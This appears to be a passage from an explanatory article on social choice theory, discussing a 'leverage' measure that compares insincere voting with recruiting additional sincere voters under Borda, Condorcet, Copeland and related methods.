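Borda has the lowest leverage of the methods in the table, but it is among the easiest to manipulate in real ballots and in the neural-network experiment. A manipulation rate measures how often insincere ballots work, without accounting for what the voters could have achieved by increasing turnout. Leverage is measured in the single election where an insincere ballot outperforms turnout the most, however rare that election is. Insincere ballots often work under Borda, but each shifts the scores by only a few points, which a few sincere ballots can also do. They seldom work under a Condorcet method, but one can sometimes resolve a cycle that extra copies of the sincere ballot would leave intact.

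Berker and colleagues argue that their measure suits voters who know little about the rest of the electorate. Recruiting like-minded people requires no poll, no calculation and no knowledge of the voting method. If finding the right insincere ballot takes more effort than recruiting *k* people, a voter is better off recruiting. The same number applies to a party that loses supporters by telling them to vote insincerely, as has happened to Australian parties under instant runoff. The measure also doesn't require utilities, which rankings do not contain.

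The idea comes from auction theory. Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under standard assumptions about the bidders, a simple auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much on average as the best possible auction without that bidder.

Now suppose every voter who votes sincerely receives *k* additional copies of their ballot. Under Borda with *k* = *q* − 2, voting sincerely is at least as good as voting insincerely, whatever the others do. Under a Condorcet method, no *k* is large enough to guarantee this. Three sincere voters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B again form a cycle, now with *k* + 1 ballots each. If C wins, the A-B-C voter can give up the bonus and cast a single B-C-A ballot. There are then *k* + 2 B-C-A ballots against *k* + 1 C-A-B ballots, so B wins.

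This is a weak reason to prefer Borda unless voters can multiply their own ballots. With a leverage of 20 in an electorate of 21, a voter would have to find almost as many new voters as there already were. Few people can do that in a committee or a city.

Xia argues more generally that a sensible measure of voters' influence cannot rest on the worst case alone. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every method can be manipulated in some election, and unless a method always elects the same candidate, there is an election in which a single ballot decides the result. Leverage distinguishes methods more finely than these yes-or-no results, but it still gives Black's method and instant runoff the same score of *n* − 1, even though they are near opposite ends of the scale in the US elections and the film ratings. The elections that give Condorcet methods high leverage are also unusual.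 In each one shown here, the sincere ballots already contain a cycle, and a single ballot can change the winner. Under impartial culture, the chance that a lone voter can manipulate shrinks like 1/√*n*, while the leverage of these methods grows in proportion to *n*.

Leverage is also not very informative about coalitions. Berker and colleagues tried extending it to groups by copying every member's ballot equally often, and found that Copeland's method then has infinite leverage with five or more candidates and any odd number of voters from 13 up. In their example, one voter ranks the candidates C-B-A-D-E and another E-D-B-A-C. The two agree only that B is better than A, so their copies cancel out in every other contest. B already beats A, so no number of copies changes who beats whom, and A still wins. If both voters put B first instead, B becomes the Condorcet winner.

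The comparison with additional ballots does not have to use the worst case. *Resource Augmentation* (2020), a book chapter on similar comparisons between algorithms, points out that researchers can combine such comparisons with a model of typical data. Berker and colleagues suggest doing this for voting by computing each method's expected leverage under a probability model or on real ballots. The result would depend on the choice of elections, as manipulation rates do, but it would weight worst cases by how often they occur.
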